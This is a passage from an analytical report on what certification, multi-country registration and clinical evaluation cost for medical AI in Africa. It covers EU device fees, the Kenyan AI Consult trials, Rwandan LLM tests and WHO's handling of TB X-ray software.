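The discount would save a micro-enterprise getting both first certificates at the average fees only about €59,000, which is under 5 percent of the average full cost. Being allowed to pay later might help a start-up more, since it could be spending its last cash on the technical file before it has sold anything.

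Notified bodies dislike the plan. Their association, Team-NB, argues in *Micro and Small Enterprise Considerations* (2026) that the work depends on expert time and careful procedure, whatever the size of the firm. Small makers often take more of that time. They tend to have little regulatory experience, so assessors find more faults in their files, ask more questions and go through more rounds of resubmission. Some choose consultants by price and get bad advice. Many have to pay for expensive clinical studies without knowing whether the design will satisfy the assessor, and may then have to repeat them. Team-NB concludes that the fair principle is "same service, same cost".

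The Commission's data don't fully fit this account, because notified bodies charged large firms more than small ones. This doesn't refute Team-NB, since large firms may have submitted more devices or riskier ones. But Team-NB's claim about effort rests mainly on the experience of organisations that would lose income.

Notified bodies don't have much income to lose. All 50 together earned €475 million in 2024, about 0.28 percent of the EU device market, according to Team-NB's *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026). Team-NB uses this figure to dismiss the Commission's estimate that its reforms would save €2.1 billion on certification, more than four times what notified bodies earn. But the savings could exceed the fees if the reforms also reduced the work of manufacturers' own staff, who account for most of the cost of certification.

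The same figure also gives a rough estimate of certification's cost to the whole industry. If fees are about a tenth of the full cost, as they are for first certificates, European certification costs makers around €5 billion a year, or 3 percent of sales. The industry as a whole can afford that, but firms with too few sales to spread the cost over struggle, and a discount on fees helps them little because fees are such a small share of the total.

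There are other objections to the discount:

- A notified body that loses money on small clients may avoid them or leave them waiting. Makers already complained of long delays in the law's first years, when there were too few notified bodies.
- It may be illegal. Taylor (2026), in *Euro Roundup*, reports on a legal opinion that calls the fee rules "invalid and unenforceable" because they conflict with the freedom to run a business. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, requested the opinion.
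- More than half of the micro and small makers selling devices in the EU are based outside it. Team-NB complains that the discount would help them compete with European firms. For a Kenyan or Indian start-up, of course, this is a point in its favour.

Team-NB would rather have public grants that cover laboratory tests and clinical studies as well as fees. It also suggests letting makers show a study plan to the notified body before paying for the study, much as the FDA already does. Another suggestion is to end the yearly re-examination of a single low- or medium-risk device that hasn't changed. Remote audits would save travel. Team-NB has an obvious interest in taxpayers paying instead of its members, but these ideas address the larger part of the bill. Early advice could be especially valuable because a failed clinical study can cost more than all the fees combined.

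Other parts of the Commission's proposal would reduce the work that certification requires. Certificates would generally no longer expire after five years, according to a UK government note, though notified bodies would still carry out periodic reviews. The proposal isn't law yet, but the European Parliament's health committee has left it largely intact, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

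### A second law from 2028

None of the Commission's figures include the cost of complying with the AI Act, whose main duties for medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments that postponed these duties, describes measures that should limit the extra cost. The Commission can lift AI Act requirements where device law already contains equivalent ones. It must also ask standards bodies for technical standards that satisfy both laws. Smaller firms, now including those with up to 749 staff, may use a simplified technical file, which notified bodies must accept.

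Nobody knows how much the second law will add to costs. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* (Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 academic articles, of which 62 raised problems with the regulatory framework. The complaints include different approaches to risk management in the two laws, confusion over how to combine the paperwork, and a lack of agreed European standards for AI devices. Some companies use FDA guidance to find their way through the European process. Several articles say the confusion slows development and raises costs significantly, but a count of articles shows only how common a complaint is, not how much the problem costs. The delay to 2028 gives makers time, but a start-up choosing its first market now still has to plan for an unknown cost.

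### Cents per visit

If a maker spread the €1.26 million cost of both average first certificates over 2 million patient visits, it would have to recover €0.63 a visit. A network the size of Penda would take about five and a half years to handle that many visits. The notified body's fees alone would come to about €0.06 a visit. In the Kenyan trial, the language model behind AI Consult cost four US cents per patient.

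The next table varies the number of visits. The middle column assumes that the maker needs only the production-quality certificate, whose cost seven makers put at €188,524.

| Visits sharing the cost | Both certificates, full cost | Production-quality certificate only | Fees for both certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72,000 (a district with 2,000 visits a month, over three years) | €17.48 | €2.62 | €1.65 |
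| 365,000 (Penda's network for one year) | €3.45 | €0.52 | €0.33 |
| 2 million | €0.63 | €0.09 | €0.06 |
| 20 million | €0.06 | €0.01 | €0.01 |
| 100 million | €0.01 | under €0.01 | under €0.01 |

If a euro and a dollar are treated as equal, certification costs more than the model until the tool has served about 31 million visits, which would take Penda's network 86 years. On the cheaper certification route, the two costs are equal at around 5 million visits, which would take the network 13 years.

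Maintaining both certificates for five years would add about €609,000, which raises the certification cost over 2 million visits from €0.63 to €0.93 per visit. The earlier illustration used an invented value of $1 of health per visit for a good tool. If that value were right, the tool would barely be worth having at this cost.

These costs per visit depend far more on volume than on regulators' fees. At 2 million visits, abolishing the fees would save six cents a visit, while spreading the cost of the same certificates over 20 million visits would save 57 cents a visit. Certification is therefore much less of a burden for a maker that can reach a large population, through a government contract or by selling in several countries, than for one that serves a single clinic chain.

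The example also uses the cost of European certification, which a Kenyan clinic doesn't need. But Kenya's device guideline calls for the same kinds of work. Salaries are lower in Nairobi than in Munich, but even if that halved the bill, certification would still cost about 31 cents a visit over 2 million visits, roughly eight times the model's fee.

### Paying again in every country

Selling in more countries spreads the cost of certification, but each country adds its own cost. *Improving the efficiency of the regulatory approvals of HIV in vitro diagnostics* (Steuerwald, Blair and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for HIV tests, drawing on a roundtable, a review of national rules, and interviews with manufacturers, global health organisations and the regulators of Ghana and Malawi.

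Device makers have to rearrange the same data into a different dossier for each regulator. One interviewee said that approval in a single country could take up to 36 months. Kenya, Nigeria, Tanzania and Egypt are among the countries that review devices of every risk class before sale, while the EU, the United States, Singapore and Brazil concentrate on the riskier ones. In Southeast Asia, a test approved in one country may need a new clinical study in the next. Companies therefore sometimes skip small, low-income countries, usually when the profit margin is low or few people there have the disease.

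Employees of Roche, Abbott and Beckman Coulter, which make diagnostics, helped write the paper, and it openly sets out to present industry's view. It doesn't name a country that went without a test for this reason. But the World Health Organization, which doesn't sell tests, also says in guidance the paper quotes that manufacturers may stay out of a market if compliance looks too expensive for its size.

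A little algebra shows why. Let F be the cost of the quality system, the technical file and the main certificates, which a maker pays once. Let R be the cost of registering in one country, n the number of countries and v the number of visits in each. Then the cost per visit is

F/(nv) + R/v

Adding countries reduces the first term, the cost per visit of the main certificates, but does not change the second, the cost per visit of national registration. Suppose that R is €30,000 for a five-year registration, an invented figure meant to cover staff time, a local representative and government fees. With ten countries and 200,000 visits in each, the main certificates cost €0.63 a visit and the national registrations add €0.15.

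Once a maker has paid F, it will enter another country only if it expects to earn more than R there. At a profit of €0.10 a visit, it needs 300,000 visits to cover €30,000, so it would skip all ten of these countries even though it had already done most of the work. Waiving the government's fee would change that decision only if the fee was a large part of R. Accepting a dossier written for another regulator might save more, because it would also save staff time.

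HIV tests are an imperfect comparison for software. Some of the burdens that Steuerwald and colleagues describe, such as laboratory checks on each batch and country-specific labels on boxes, hardly apply to a program. Delay is probably worse for software, since after 36 months a maker may well have replaced the model under review. The World Health Organization's faster procedure for prequalified tests has a target of national approval within 90 days, which two of the six African countries in a pilot met. But the product has to keep the same version, design and instructions, which would be hard for an AI tool that is updated often.

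HIV tests also have rich buyers, which most AI tools lack. Donors and UN agencies buy the tests in bulk and often require prequalification. By December 2024 the World Health Organization had prequalified 68 HIV diagnostics, mostly from makers in high-income countries. Many makers were evidently willing to pay for a demanding review when they expected large orders.

In Europe, some manufacturers seem to withdraw devices when the market is too small, but nobody has measured how many. "Orphan" devices serve very few patients, so their makers face much the same problem as a company selling to a small, poor country. An industry survey cited by the European Commission found in 2024 that only 52 percent of manufacturers intended to move their orphan devices to the new EU rules, and 29 percent planned to move none. Manufacturers that had dropped devices gave reasons such as "revenue not justifying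 approval". The survey may overstate the damage, because manufacturers were reporting their intentions to a trade association during a lobbying campaign. The Commission says it can't credibly estimate how far the rules alone have reduced supply. In 2025, when manufacturers first had to warn authorities of interruptions that could endanger patients, the authorities received about 40 warnings, a third of them for devices with no alternative.

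Large companies that have already certified a product for Europe or the United States can bear these costs most easily. To enter Kenya, they pay only R and the cost of any local testing the country requires. A Kenyan start-up must also recover F, from patients who can pay much less than those in Europe or the United States. Stricter requirements could therefore leave Kenyan clinics with plenty of AI products, but nearly all of them designed for other countries.

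## What testing costs and finds: language models in Kenya and Rwanda

Makers spend much of their certification money on evidence, and a new kind of AI tool may need new studies on patients. Researchers in Kenya and Rwanda have run several studies of large language models. Results were much better in the studies that graded written work than in the one that followed patients.

No device regulator required the study that followed patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided AI Consult, the tool that checks clinical officers' notes at Penda Health, was outside its remit, so their 2025 trial needed no device approval. The Board published its guideline on software in 2026.

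### Fewer errors in the notes

On 30 January 2025 Penda switched on AI Consult for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 Nairobi clinics. Korom and colleagues, most of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits from the next eleven weeks. The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

The 40,000 visits were too many to review, so the team sent notes from a random sample of 5,666 to 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had used AI. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows how many fewer errors the AI group made, so a negative number means it made more. The brackets hold 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

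| Type of error | First month | From March, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% fewer (5 to 27) | 32% fewer (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 14% fewer (3 to 24) | 10% fewer (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer (−6 to 17) | 16% fewer (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% fewer (−3 to 11) | 13% fewer (7 to 18) |

In the first month, clinicians using the tool often left red alerts unresolved. Penda also ran the tool silently for the other group, logging alerts that clinicians didn't see, and the two groups ended about as many visits with a red alert unresolved. Managers then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. Engineers also made the tool faster. By the end, the AI group left red alerts unresolved in about 20 percent of visits, compared with 40 percent in the other group. A clinic that buys the software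 without the coaching may get results closer to those of the first month, and the fee of four cents a patient doesn't include coaching.

The published figures imply that, without AI, physicians found a diagnostic error in about 35 percent of visits and a treatment error in about 57 percent. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that these unusually high rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated AI's apparent benefit. Physicians who graded the same visit agreed only modestly, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because random disagreement usually hides a real effect and seldom creates a false one, it isn't a strong reason to doubt the result.

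A bigger problem is that the graders saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end the AI group's typical note ran to 600 characters, compared with 490 in the group without AI. If two officers listen to a child's chest but only the one with AI writes it down, the graders would mark the other as having made an error, although the care was the same. This could explain much of the improvement in history-taking. It explains less of the improvement in treatment, because a fuller description of the patient doesn't correct a wrong prescription.

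Eight days after a visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39 percent of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to quality, since those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted. Visits were longer in the AI group, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0, which matters when other patients are waiting.

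Korom and colleagues also tried a cheaper way of grading the notes, using two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. The models agreed with the physicians at least as well as the physicians agreed with each other, and their grades showed a larger drop in treatment errors, of 22 and 19 percent. This is encouraging for health systems that can't afford 108 physicians, but Korom and colleagues note that a model may give higher grades to notes that a clinician has already revised to pass a similar model's checks.

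### Following 9,691 patients

The randomised trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. According to GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa*, its senior author, Bilal Mateen of PATH, wanted to know whether AI Consult reduced "the rate of treatment failures". A statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 without it. Over twelve weeks, 9,691 patients at 16 clinics took part. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and PATH sponsored it. The tool still ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop it, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

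Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing whether the officer had used AI. This procedure costs far more than reading notes, but the team lost track of only about 1 percent of patients.

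Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this means roughly 23 percent fewer failures with AI. The interval runs from 45 percent fewer to 8 percent more, so the trial did not prove a benefit.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

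AI looks slightly worse in the raw percentages but better in the adjusted ratio, probably because the share of patients seen with AI varied widely between clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. The numbers were 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 329 and 24 at Kawangware. If treatment fails more often in the clinics where most of the AI group was treated, perhaps because people there arrive sicker, the raw failure rate can be higher with AI even if AI doesn't cause the failures.

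This example with invented numbers shows how far that can go:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3%) | 8 in 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 in 200 (0.5%) | 10 in 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 31 in 1,200 (2.6%) | 18 in 1,200 (1.5%) |

AI does better within each clinic but worse when the clinics' results are combined. Adjustment compares patients within the same clinic and accounts for some officers having more failures than others, whatever software they use.

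The adjusted figure is the better one, and it was the trial's main analysis, but it is based on little data. There were 196 failures among 103 officers, fewer than two each, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but their model pulls a clinic's estimate towards the overall average when the clinic has little data, so the estimates were bound to be similar. The team also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other, a difference that could matter if many of the missing patients had got worse. A modest benefit seems more likely than harm, but its size is still too uncertain to put a number on.

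Some features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. Some in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study. Clinicians in that study seemed to learn from the tool, as the share of their visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45 to 35 percent. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice. In the earlier study, the drop in treatment errors was clear only after Penda started urging clinicians to follow it.

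Penda's care was also already good. Korom and colleagues say that an older, non-AI system of automatic reminders helped raise Penda's adherence to treatment guidelines from 40 percent, the national level, to over 90 percent within a year. A clinic without such reminders might gain more from AI Consult than Penda did, but it might also get most of that gain from the reminders alone.

### Good advice that officers didn't follow

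The trial confirmed that AI improves notes. The expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were each about 70 percent higher with AI. *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026), epocrates' summary for doctors, says clinicians were "about 70% more likely" to record an appropriate diagnosis. That overstates the effect, because when most diagnoses are already appropriate, a large rise in the odds means a much smaller rise in the share of appropriate diagnoses.

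The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 49 percent of the advice definitely safe and appropriate, 42 percent mostly so, and 4 percent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel thought the officer's decision was justified in 28 percent.

These figures suggest one reason why better advice might not improve health. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, gives another in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. He says many primary care patients have illnesses that go away by themselves. An officer who prescribes a needless antibiotic for a cold has made an error, but the patient will probably feel fine within two weeks.

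The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. But finding no attributable cases among about 4,700 patients is compatible with a true rate of about 6 in 10,000, which would mean roughly 250 people seriously harmed each year across Penda's approximately 400,000 annual visits. The paper's summary calls the tool safe, but its discussion warns that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

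Patients treated with AI spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, a saving of nearly four times the model's fee. Prescribing rates among patients with fever didn't change, so officers may have chosen cheaper drugs. Agweyu and colleagues found the saving in an unplanned analysis that leaves out the cost of installing and supporting the software. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes seen in the earlier study had nearly disappeared.

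### Questions from Rwandan health workers

Community health workers in Rwanda have much less training than clinical officers and would benefit from having an expert to call. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, asked whether a language model could serve as one. In four districts, 101 health workers used their phones to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Nurses removed unclear questions, leaving 5,609. Fourteen general practitioners and six senior nurses answered nearly all of them, and so did five models.

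Six senior Rwandan doctors then scored the answers to about 500 questions on 11 measures, including accuracy, possible harm and fit with local conditions. In English, the averages out of 5 were:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash (Google) | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 4.53 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |

All five models scored higher than the local clinicians. Gemini outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron, scored lowest of the five. Scores fell by about 0.15 points when the models were given health workers' questions in Kinyarwanda, except for Meditron, whose answers were unusable.

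The doctors seem to have liked long, well-organised answers. Clinicians did well at leaving out irrelevant material but lost points for omitting important information. The study paid them per answer, which doesn't encourage long ones. A health worker in someone's home might prefer a short answer.

More importantly, these health workers now follow a fixed set of questions and decide for themselves, without a general practitioner on the phone. A fair test would measure whether they make better decisions with the model than without it. PATH has started on this with a "silent" trial, described in its *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025). The health worker's phone records a real consultation, a model suggests a diagnosis and whether to refer the patient, and experts grade the suggestions. Nobody in the room sees the suggestions, so they can't hurt anyone.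 But a silent trial can't show whether health workers would follow the advice, and much of AI Consult's good advice wasn't followed.

The same Gates Foundation grant paid for the Rwandan questions study and the Kenyan trial, and Mateen was senior author of both. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan technology company, built the software and collected the data. Much of the evidence on language models in African clinics comes from a small group of researchers and funders, though this doesn't make the findings wrong.

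### An answer is cheap and checking it isn't

A model's answer cost $0.0035 in English and $0.0044 in Kinyarwanda, which models process less efficiently. A general practitioner's answer cost $5.43 and a nurse's $3.80. Rutunda and colleagues describe the models as over 500 times cheaper, a conservative figure, since even nurses' answers cost more than 800 times as much. They also say they probably paid clinicians more than a permanent service would.

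The doctors who checked the answers earned $9.17 per assessment. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. If each asked one question every working day, checking all the answers would cost more than $13 million a year, even if doctors were paid a tenth as much per assessment. Generating the answers would cost about $63,000 at the Kinyarwanda price, so human checking would make the service about 200 times more expensive.

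Rutunda and colleagues conclude that monitoring must become automatic, but sampling could help sooner. If about 4 percent of answers are unsafe, a random sample of 1,500 is enough to estimate that share to within one percentage point. Having one doctor assess each answer in the sample would cost about $14,000 in total at the full rate. Sampling would show a ministry whether the service was getting worse, though it wouldn't catch a particular bad answer before a health worker acted on it.

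### OpenEvidence and 45 clinicians

OpenEvidence, an American company, makes a tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature and cites its sources. *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting*, a January 2026 announcement by the global health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, describes its partnership with OpenEvidence and the Rwanda Biomedical Center, the government's health agency. Since late 2025, 45 Rwandan physicians and nurses have used the tool for free and flagged answers that don't suit their setting, such as advice that assumes the use of a drug approved in the United States. The company plans to adapt the tool in response.

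This is a sensible and probably cheap way to find faults. It is not yet evidence that the tool works in Rwanda, because the announcement gives no scores or error rates, only the chief executive's remark that the company is "encouraged by the early results".

A small study supports the concern about local fit. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, looked up ten common conditions on OpenEvidence. They rated 88 percent of the results completely or almost entirely accurate, but the results matched treatment guidelines better for American clinicians than for the others. The raters also wrote the study, and they made only 80 assessments.

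### How many patients it takes to prove a benefit

The Kenyan trial was large by the standards of AI research and still couldn't settle the question. The standard formula for comparing two proportions shows why. If p₁ is the failure rate without the tool and p₂ the rate with it, the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 gives the trial at most a 5 percent chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives it 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that does exist. Suppose the tool cuts failures from 2 percent to 1.6 percent. The bracket is then 0.0353, the squared difference is 0.000016, and n is about 17,300. Because the difference is squared, halving the benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

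A trial that assigns officers needs more patients than this. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied the total by 1.5 to account for this, assuming about 90 patients per officer, and the table uses the same multiplier.

| Failure rate falls from 2% to | Patients per group, before clustering | Both groups, after clustering | Officers needed |
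|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 | 77 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,400 | 360 |
| 1.6% | 17,300 | 52,000 | 578 |
| 1.8% | 73,100 | 219,400 | 2,438 |

The trial's planners hoped the tool would halve failures, as in the first row, and recruited about 9,000 patients to allow for dropouts. The second row is close to their best estimate of the tool's actual effect, about five failures prevented per 1,000 patients. Planning a new trial around that estimate would be risky, because the true effect could easily be smaller.

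Penda can't reach the lower rows by running the trial for longer. The multiplier of 1.5 implies a correlation of about 0.0056 between patients of the same officer. At that correlation, a group of k officers can provide no more information than k/0.0056 independent patients, however many patients the officers see. For a group of 51, that limit is about 9,000, which is short of the 10,800 in the second row. Penda would need more officers, but it has only a little over 100. Having each officer alternate between working with and without AI would make the comparison more efficient, but officers would carry what they had learned from the tool into the periods without it.

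Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The paper puts the number at more than 100,000 for rare events such as hospitalisation and death. The sample-size formula gives a similar figure. Detecting a fall of a quarter in those events, from the 0.37 percent seen without AI, takes about 120,000 patients before allowing for clustering. At the pace of the Kenyan trial, enrolling 139,000 people would take more than three years. The Kenyan trial's results appeared in June 2026, eleven months after the last patient joined, and GPT-4o was already an old model by then.

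Ruling out a large harm is much easier. If the tool makes no difference, a trial needs about 3,100 patients per group to show that it causes no more than 10 extra failures per 1,000 patients. Adjusting for clustering brings the total to about 9,200, nearly the size of Penda's trial. Agweyu and colleagues didn't set such a limit in advance, so they can't formally claim to have met it. But their range, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, makes a large harm unlikely.

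A benefit can also be worth having even if it is too small to prove. If AI Consult cuts failures from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, it prevents one failure for every 500 patients, at a cost of $20 in model fees. Many health ministries would pay that, even after adding the cost of support and training, but they would never be able to tell from their own data whether they were getting the benefit.

### Who pays for proof

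The paper on the Kenyan trial names its grant but does not report what the trial cost, though budgets for similar work give some idea. The Gates Foundation's grant entry *Ecole Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne* (2024) records $6,133,140 over 35 months for a Swiss university to evaluate language models that support clinical decisions in five African countries. That is nearly five times the average cost of both first European certificates, and would pay AI Consult's model fees at Penda for about 400 years. The foundation's *eHealth Africa* (2024) lists a much smaller grant of $220,123 for a nine-month study of feasibility and impact in Nigerian primary care.

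Donors have since set up a larger fund. HIFA's *Apply Now*, a notice on a health information forum, describes $60 million from the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation to evaluate AI tools that frontline health workers in Africa and Asia already use. Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a grants directory, lists a maximum of $1 million or $3 million per evaluation, depending on the type. At $3 million each, the fund would cover 20 evaluations.

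When the expected benefit is small, a trial needs so many patients that even $3 million is a tight budget. Spread over the 219,400 patients in the last row of the table, $3 million comes to less than $14 each, which has to cover asking for consent, phoning the patient at least twice, having physicians judge the failures, and the salaries of trial staff. Relying on a clinic's routine records and follow-up calls would be cheaper, but at Penda fewer than four in ten patients answered those calls.

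Grading the tool's advice costs very little by comparison. Penda offers other groups a test copy of AI Consult for $700 plus up to $500 a month. With three months' access and 1,500 assessments at the Rwandan rate, a health ministry could check the tool against its own guidelines for about $16,000, plus someone's time to prepare the cases.

If a regulator accepts this kind of evidence, a ministry or a mid-sized clinic chain can afford the testing, but the regulator would be relying on measures that improved at Penda without a proven gain for patients. Proving a modest benefit would take a trial with several times as many clinicians as Penda employs. If the regulator required that proof and no donor paid for the trial, AI Consult would be priced out, whether or not it helps patients.

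## Image-reading AI for tuberculosis and cervical cancer

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) has gone through far more official checks than AI Consult, and it is probably the most widely used medical AI in poorer countries. X-rays are good at picking up TB, but some places have only one radiologist per million people to read them, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026). PATH's *Diagnosing TB earlier with AI-enabled X-rays* describes a hospital in western Kenya where a portable X-ray machine with AI identifies possible cases within minutes.

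### Choosing a threshold

The software gives each X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 100, for how strongly the lungs suggest TB. It also marks the suspicious areas on a copy of the image, as Malaysia's Ministry of Health explains in *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray*. A health programme picks a threshold, and anyone who scores above it gives sputum for a laboratory test, because the score isn't a diagnosis.

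The table shows the trade-off with invented accuracy figures. A programme X-rays 10,000 people, of whom 200 have TB.

| Threshold | Cases found | Cases missed | Sputum tests | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 | 10 | 4,110 | 22 |
| Middle | 180 | 20 | 2,630 | 15 |
| High | 160 | 40 | 1,336 | 8 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one finds 20 more cases and requires about 65 extra tests for each additional case. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds 10 more and requires 148 extra tests for each. The best threshold depends on how many tests the programme can afford.

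The maker can't set one threshold for everyone, because the same score means different things in different places. X-rays produce more false alarms where HIV and past TB are common, as Scott (2025) notes in *The Lancet Global Health*. If false alarms at the middle threshold rose from 25 to 40 percent of people without TB, the programme would need 4,100 tests instead of 2,630 and would find no more cases. A new version of the software may also score the same image differently.

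In Tondo, a district of Manila, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) repeatedly adjusted its software's threshold for sending people for a sputum test. Min (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, reports that radiologists there had been sending 35 percent of people for the test. Staff started the software at a threshold of 25, which matched that rate in the earlier data. Two weeks later the actual rate was 37.5 percent, so they raised the threshold to 28, and after eight months they raised it to 32. The last change cut the share of people sent for a test from 32.6 percent to under 25 percent, and the share found to have TB fell from 4.9 to 4.2 percent. That meant at least 76 fewer tests and seven fewer cases found for every 1,000 people screened. Some of the drop in cases may be chance, since the team was screening different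 people by then.

MSF can't know how many cases it missed in total, because people who scored below the threshold didn't give sputum. A threshold that is too low soon overloads the laboratory, but one that is too high can go unnoticed for years.

MSF also had six months of radiologists' decisions to start from, but a clinic that wants the software because it has no radiologist won't have those. The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD) Technology with Ultraportable X-Ray Devices* lists methods ranging from full operational research to "set and forget". In *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, Carnimeo reports that staff in Manila stressed that they had to understand the software's limits before they could set a threshold.

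### Two rounds of approval in four years

The World Health Organization (WHO) first backed the software in 2021, recommending that programs "may be used in place of human readers" to screen people aged 15 and over (WHO, 2021). The recommendation was conditional, and WHO rated the evidence as low certainty. The evidence came from three evaluations that compared three products with human readers. Their methods differed too much to combine the results, so WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives only ranges.

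By June 2022, two of the evaluated products already had newer versions (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, 2022). WHO didn't invite makers to submit software for another evaluation until 2024. FIND, a non-profit in Geneva, then tested the programs on its own platform. It tested them for two uses, screening in the community and in health facilities, according to WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025). WHO's advisers reviewed the results in January 2025, and in June WHO announced that six products had met its standards (statement republished by EATG as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB*, 2025).

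WHO's announcement names no funder for FIND's tests. Whoever paid, one round of testing served every country that follows WHO's advice.

Developers could have waited about four years for WHO to approve a program released just after the 2021 recommendation, and about three for a new version released in 2022. Health programmes didn't necessarily wait for approval. MSF was using version 7 of Delft Imaging's program in Manila in November 2022, more than two years before WHO's second round.

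### What prequalification asks for

WHO also decided to open prequalification, the listing that donors consult when they buy, to this software. It published the specification in 2025. In a draft from the year before, WHO (2024) asked makers for:

- a certified quality management system and evidence that a regulator has authorised the product;
- accuracy on X-rays the program hadn't trained on, from at least two regions of the world, checked against laboratory results and at least three radiologists;
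- test images that include people with HIV, previous TB and other conditions that could affect accuracy;
- evidence that the intended staff can use it in poorer countries, both online and offline.

WHO said a prospective clinical trial, which would follow new patients, was "not essential". Its recommended study sizes are still large:

| Type of study | Recommended size | People with TB |
|---|---|---|
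| Images chosen because the patient's TB status is known | At least 760 with TB and over 1,500 without | 760 |
| Triage, if 10 percent have TB | Over 3,100 | About 310 |
| Screening, if 2 percent have TB | Over 15,350 | About 307 |

The studies in the last two rows need about the same number of people with TB, but a screening study has to examine five times as many people to find them. It also has to give everyone a laboratory test, including people with clear X-rays. If each test costs $10, testing alone would cost more than $150,000. MSF took a year to screen 14,739 people in Manila and sent only about a third of them for testing. Using stored images is far cheaper, but WHO wanted them mainly as a supplement.

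WHO's fees are small in comparison. Its *Prequalification Procedure and Fees* lists $18,700 for a full assessment in 2026 and $8,800 for the short route for products approved elsewhere. Makers then pay $4,400 a year, plus $3,300 whenever WHO assesses a change. Five years on the short route, with one assessed change a year, would cost about $47,000. At CHAI's negotiated price of about $2,500 a year per X-ray machine, four machines would bring in about $50,000 over the same period.

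Prequalification has been slow to start. In April 2026 WHO was still looking for experts to review manufacturers' files, according to its notice *Consultant for Medical Device Prequalification Assessment* (2026). On 25 September it announced the expansion of prequalification, Europa Press reported in *La OMS amplía su programa de precalificación de dispositivos médicos con anticonceptivos* (2026). WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices* still describes the assessments as a pilot. WHO does not appear to have prequalified any TB software by early December 2026.

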